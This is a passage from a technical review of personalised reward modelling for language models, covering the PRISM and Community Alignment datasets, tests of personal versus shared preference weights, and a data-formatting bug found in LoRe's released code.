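All these designs give a person the same weights for every prompt, but the person's preferences can still vary with the prompt because the features can depend on it. For example, the model can represent the doctor who likes detail only in medical answers if it has one feature for detail in those answers and another for detail in answers to simple factual questions. She then has a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. PAL-B makes its prototypes depend on the prompt in this way.

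But the model has to learn such features from the annotators' choices. If the annotators who like detail in medical answers also like it everywhere else, a single feature for detail predicts their choices just as well. The doctor then gets one weight for both kinds of question, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

The same limit applies to any taste that the features do not capture. Suppose a newcomer cares only about whether an answer cites its sources, and no feature responds to citations. If two answers differ only in their citations, their features are identical, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. If answers with citations also tend to be longer, the logistic regression will give the newcomer a positive weight on length, and the model will favour long answers even when they cite nothing. More comparisons from this newcomer would only make that weight more precise.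 The developer would have to retrain the features on comparisons from people who care about citations.

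## Testing personal weights on PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each choice, which most preference datasets don't, so researchers can use them to check whether shared features capture what real people disagree about. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used both datasets to test whether personal weights predict people's choices better than one set of weights for everyone, and found no reliable gain.

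### Two datasets that record who answered

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, and up to four of 21 language models responded. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two responses at each later turn. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words to reduce the influence of length on the ratings.

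In the representative US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating. Model rankings also varied by region and topic. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

These figures don't prove that people have lasting differences in taste. If everyone scored the most popular model 0.9 higher than each of three equal rivals, a logit with shared weights would predict that it wins 45% of the time. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so the models were given different questions in different regions.

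In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that PRISM's responses are too similar to reveal many differences in values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using responses chosen to express different values, such as religious and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. This range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Four responses drawn in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

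The researchers then tested whether the similarity matters for training. They used a language model to relabel PRISM comparisons so that the preferred response was always the one closer to a particular value, such as tradition. Training chatbots on PRISM's original responses barely increased how much they expressed that value. When the researchers replaced the responses with deliberately varied ones, the fine-tuned chatbots usually won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with their original versions. A dataset can therefore fail to reveal a preference because the responses gave people no chance to express it.

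Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected next, uses varied responses. Its 3,603 paid annotators come from the same five countries and chose the best of four responses at each turn. (Eldagla and colleagues describe it as a 15,000-participant study, but that figure belongs to the survey.)

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons, each between two or more responses | 27,172 | 233,319 |
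| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | 0 | 2,582 |
| Opening responses | Independent answers from different models | Three written to express different values and one ordinary answer |

### A population part and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues start with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which turns each response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They freeze the embedding and learn a small number of shared features, each a weighted sum of those numbers. They then split the weights of person u into two parts:

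w_u = w̄ + δ_u, so that r_u(x) = (w̄ + δ_u)·φ(x).

The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δ_u, is person u's difference from it. Weights can be positive or negative, unlike in LoRe, where they are shares of base rewards. Training fits the features and both parts together, with separate penalties on the size of each part.

The researchers measure what the personal parts contribute by setting them all to zero after fitting and checking how much accuracy changes. In the 60/40 population, the population part would be close to the average weight of 0.4, and the personal parts would be about +1.6 and −2.4. Setting the personal parts to zero would cut accuracy from 88.1% to 57.6% for items that differ by 1.

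On Community Alignment, the test used 200 annotators who answered in English and had at least 50 pairs each. The median annotator had 225 pairs, probably from about 75 choices, since choosing one response out of four produces three pairs. The researchers set aside 20% of conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for testing.

The base reward model predicted 64.0% of the test pairs correctly. With five or more features, the new model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate. Removing the personal parts lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.19 points between runs. The improvement over the base model therefore came from the shared weights.

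A strong penalty could produce the same result by forcing the personal parts towards zero, and everyone's fitted weights did point in nearly the same direction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths, including zero. Without a penalty, the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Accuracy did not improve for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs either. The penalty is unlikely to explain the result, but training also stopped when the validation loss levelled off, which could keep the personal parts small. The standard deviations describe different runs on the same 200 people, so they understate the uncertainty about other annotators.

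The result on PRISM was similar. Across 1,029 participants, with a median of 15 test pairs each, weights fitted to a participant predicted that participant's choices about as well as weights fitted to someone else. On one split of the data, the population weights predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the base reward model.

Another test simulated the arrival of new users. The researchers learned the features and population weights from 140 Community Alignment annotators, froze them, and fitted only a personal part for each of the other 60.

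| Pairs from each new person | Population weights only | With a personal part | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

Personal weights never helped, but most of the differences were about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that personal weights do harm. The population weights beat the base model by 2.9 points on these new people, almost the same gain as on the people used for training. Personal weights did clearly help Barreto and colleagues' simulated new users after ten answers, but those users answered without noise.

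### Planted differences

A null result is informative only if the method would have found differences had they existed. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by simulating 60 people, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. The simulated people all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and they disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. Personal weights predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by everyone.

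This population was easier to model than a real one because the simulated people made no errors and the researchers left out pairs on which a person was nearly indifferent. Even so, in a separate test, the method matched only about half of the simulated people to the right set of tastes. It can evidently predict choices well without fully identifying each person's weights.

The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They picked one direction in the embedding and divided participants into two groups with opposite preferences along it. In every pair, they removed the existing difference along that direction and added an artificial one that matched the participant's group. The planted difference was half as long as the typical difference between two responses. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted difference to 83% with it.

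So 15 pairs are enough to detect a strong, simple disagreement, but the planted signal was very strong. If the differences between real responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference in any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, and the planted difference would be 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less even, so the true ratio could be much smaller. The researchers reported only one larger strength and none between zero and one half, so the control doesn't show how weak a preference the method could detect.

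Other methods also learn strongly opposed preferences easily. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 users in four equal groups, which differed in whether they liked elementary or advanced answers and humorous or serious ones. A shared reward model predicted 50.4% of their choices. After ten training steps on each user's own data, accuracy reached 93.5%. Each user's data contained more than 1,000 choices.

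### The fault in LoRe's code

The null result conflicts with the 10-point gain over shared weights that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM. While trying to reproduce that gain, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code that prepares the data. The code stored the chosen response as text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response appeared inside brackets and quotation marks when the code inserted it into a conversation.

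A reward model could therefore tell the responses apart by their punctuation, without learning anything about preferences. The test data had the same flaw, so held-out accuracy did not expose it. LoRe reached about 98% accuracy on the flawed data. When the researchers formatted both responses the same way, its accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model's.

It is not completely clear how the formatting fault relates to the published figures. Bose and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.0%, not 98%, and the brackets marked the rejected response for everyone, so they should have helped shared weights as much as personal ones. Eldagla and colleagues say that LoRe's creators, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to the formatting fault. The code also mistakenly took the reference weights from an internal layer of the base model instead of from the layer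 that computes the reward.

After both corrections, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base model on Community Alignment. It clearly overfit, predicting 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only about 61% of the test pairs. In these runs, the researchers switched off the part of LoRe that pulls its features towards the base model's weights, which they described as the most favourable setting for LoRe. That seems doubtful, because a strong enough pull would have reproduced the base model, which was more accurate. The comparison may therefore understate what a well-tuned version of LoRe can do.

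### What could hide personal preferences

Modest differences between people are hard to detect when their answers are noisy. Suppose that differences between responses are equally likely to point in any direction, that each person's weight vector lies 30° from the population's, and that answers contain enough normally distributed noise that a person's true weights would predict only 70% of them. The population weights would then predict 67%, so knowing a person's weights perfectly would add only 3 points of accuracy. Yet two people whose departures from the population are unrelated would prefer different responses on about 23% of pairs.

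A developer has to estimate those weights. With eight features, estimating a person's vector to within 30° from that person's answers alone would take roughly 95 independent comparisons, and the estimate would only match the accuracy of the population weights. Starting from the population weights would require fewer comparisons, but the gain would still be less than 3 points.

By this standard, both datasets are small. The median person in the Community Alignment test supplied about 45 choices for training, and those with 250 pairs supplied about 50. A choice among four responses contains more information than one comparison, but these numbers are still low for detecting modest differences. So the lack of a gain among people with the most data is only limited evidence against this explanation. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) adds some evidence from other models that predict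 individual annotators' opinions of texts. These models were not significantly more accurate for people who had supplied more annotations, but were more accurate for people who agreed with others. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if the same person answered more questions.

People's judgments in this setting are noisy. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them both rate and rank four conversations. Participants ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time, even though they made both judgments in the same session. Their stated preferences were more stable. When they saw their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with a general statement is easier than judging similar responses consistently.

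The features may also fail to capture what people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights worked much better on features learned with the annotators' identities than on those of an ordinary reward model. Eldagla and colleagues also used identities to learn their features, but could build them only from a frozen embedding. If that embedding barely encodes whether an answer sounds religious, no weighted sum of its numbers can represent a strong taste for religious answers. In PRISM, such a taste could also go undetected because the responses were too similar, but this is a less likely explanation for Community Alignment, whose opening responses were deliberately varied.

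Another possibility is that people's weights depend on the topic. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that someone may want direct answers to one kind of question and cautious answers to another. A single personal part would average the two, and the average could be close to the population's weights. The paper argues for this but doesn't measure it. Testing it would require enough answers from each person to fit separate weights for different topics.

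Some lasting differences between people cannot affect accuracy on pairs. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, found that some PRISM participants give higher scores overall and some spread their scores more widely. For each participant, Raj fitted a straight line from a shared reward to their ratings, and pulled the line towards the average when there was little data. This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. Much of the improvement came from differences in people's average ratings, which appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards.

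The null result shows only that linear weights on one frozen embedding captured no useful personal signal in this amount of data. Many explanations remain, so people may still want different things. In the main test, about a third of choices remained unpredicted, and accuracy alone doesn't measure how much of that third is disagreement and how much is noise. An average change near zero could also hide gains for a few people with unusual tastes and small losses for the rest. These few people matter because *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found that existing models are least accurate for people with unpopular opinions.

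### Studies that did find gains

Several studies have reported gains from human data, but their designs make most of them hard to compare with the null result. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups with similar preferences and trained a reward model for each. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone.

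These gains are about one point or less, and the researchers give no error bars and call the work preliminary. They also don't report how well the shared model did on each group, so one group may have been easier to predict. All three models' accuracy was close to chance. On the same collection of summaries, Bose and colleagues' linear model with shared weights reached at least 60%, so a better shared model would have helped far more than splitting the annotators did.

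LoRe reported larger gains on the Reddit summaries, of 2.4 to 6.2 points, where it had far more answers from each person than on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues did not retest LoRe on the summaries. The original results on PRISM were less favourable to personal methods in general than LoRe's figure suggests. For newcomers, PAL reached 59.0% and variational preference learning 58.2%, both below the 61.0% reached with shared weights. The formatting fault may have affected these figures too.

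The choice of test data can also favour personal methods. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, which keeps only 723 of PRISM's participants, selected because their data seemed most suitable for personalisation. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses the benchmark, its PRISM portion also leaves out pairs with a quality difference below 10%. Removing near-ties reduces noise, and selecting participants increases the share of people with distinctive preferences. A method could therefore show a gain on this benchmark but no measurable gain across all of PRISM.

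The best evidence of a small benefit comes from the returning PRISM participants. Kirk and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to train one language model on everyone's preferences and another that also learned a personal mixture of shared components for each participant. Without knowing which was which, participants then talked to both models, an untrained version, and a version whose prompt described the participant.

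| Model | Chosen as the best opening response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the untrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No training on PRISM | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings. Personal training added 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. Its lead in opening choices was just short of significance after a correction for multiple tests, and its lead in final rankings was not significant. When participants chose one of the two trained models, they chose the personal one 52.7% of the time.

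A test like Eldagla and colleagues' could easily miss a benefit this small, but the two studies also measured different things. The returning participants judged new responses that language models had written for them, while the reward models predicted choices between existing responses. A language model can change many aspects of a response at once, so slight preferences that rarely decide a choice between two existing responses may still add up.

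Simulated participants would not have been a reliable substitute. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's profile and asked it to rank the same conversations. It identified the person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, and its rankings put the pooled model slightly ahead of the personal one. Much of the earlier evidence for personal weights comes from simulated users of this kind.

In the experiment with returning participants, nobody talked to a model adapted to someone else. That comparison would have been useful because the personal model had a different training objective and extra parameters, which might have improved its answers for everyone. If participants liked another person's model as much as their own, the small gain would not be due to personal preferences.
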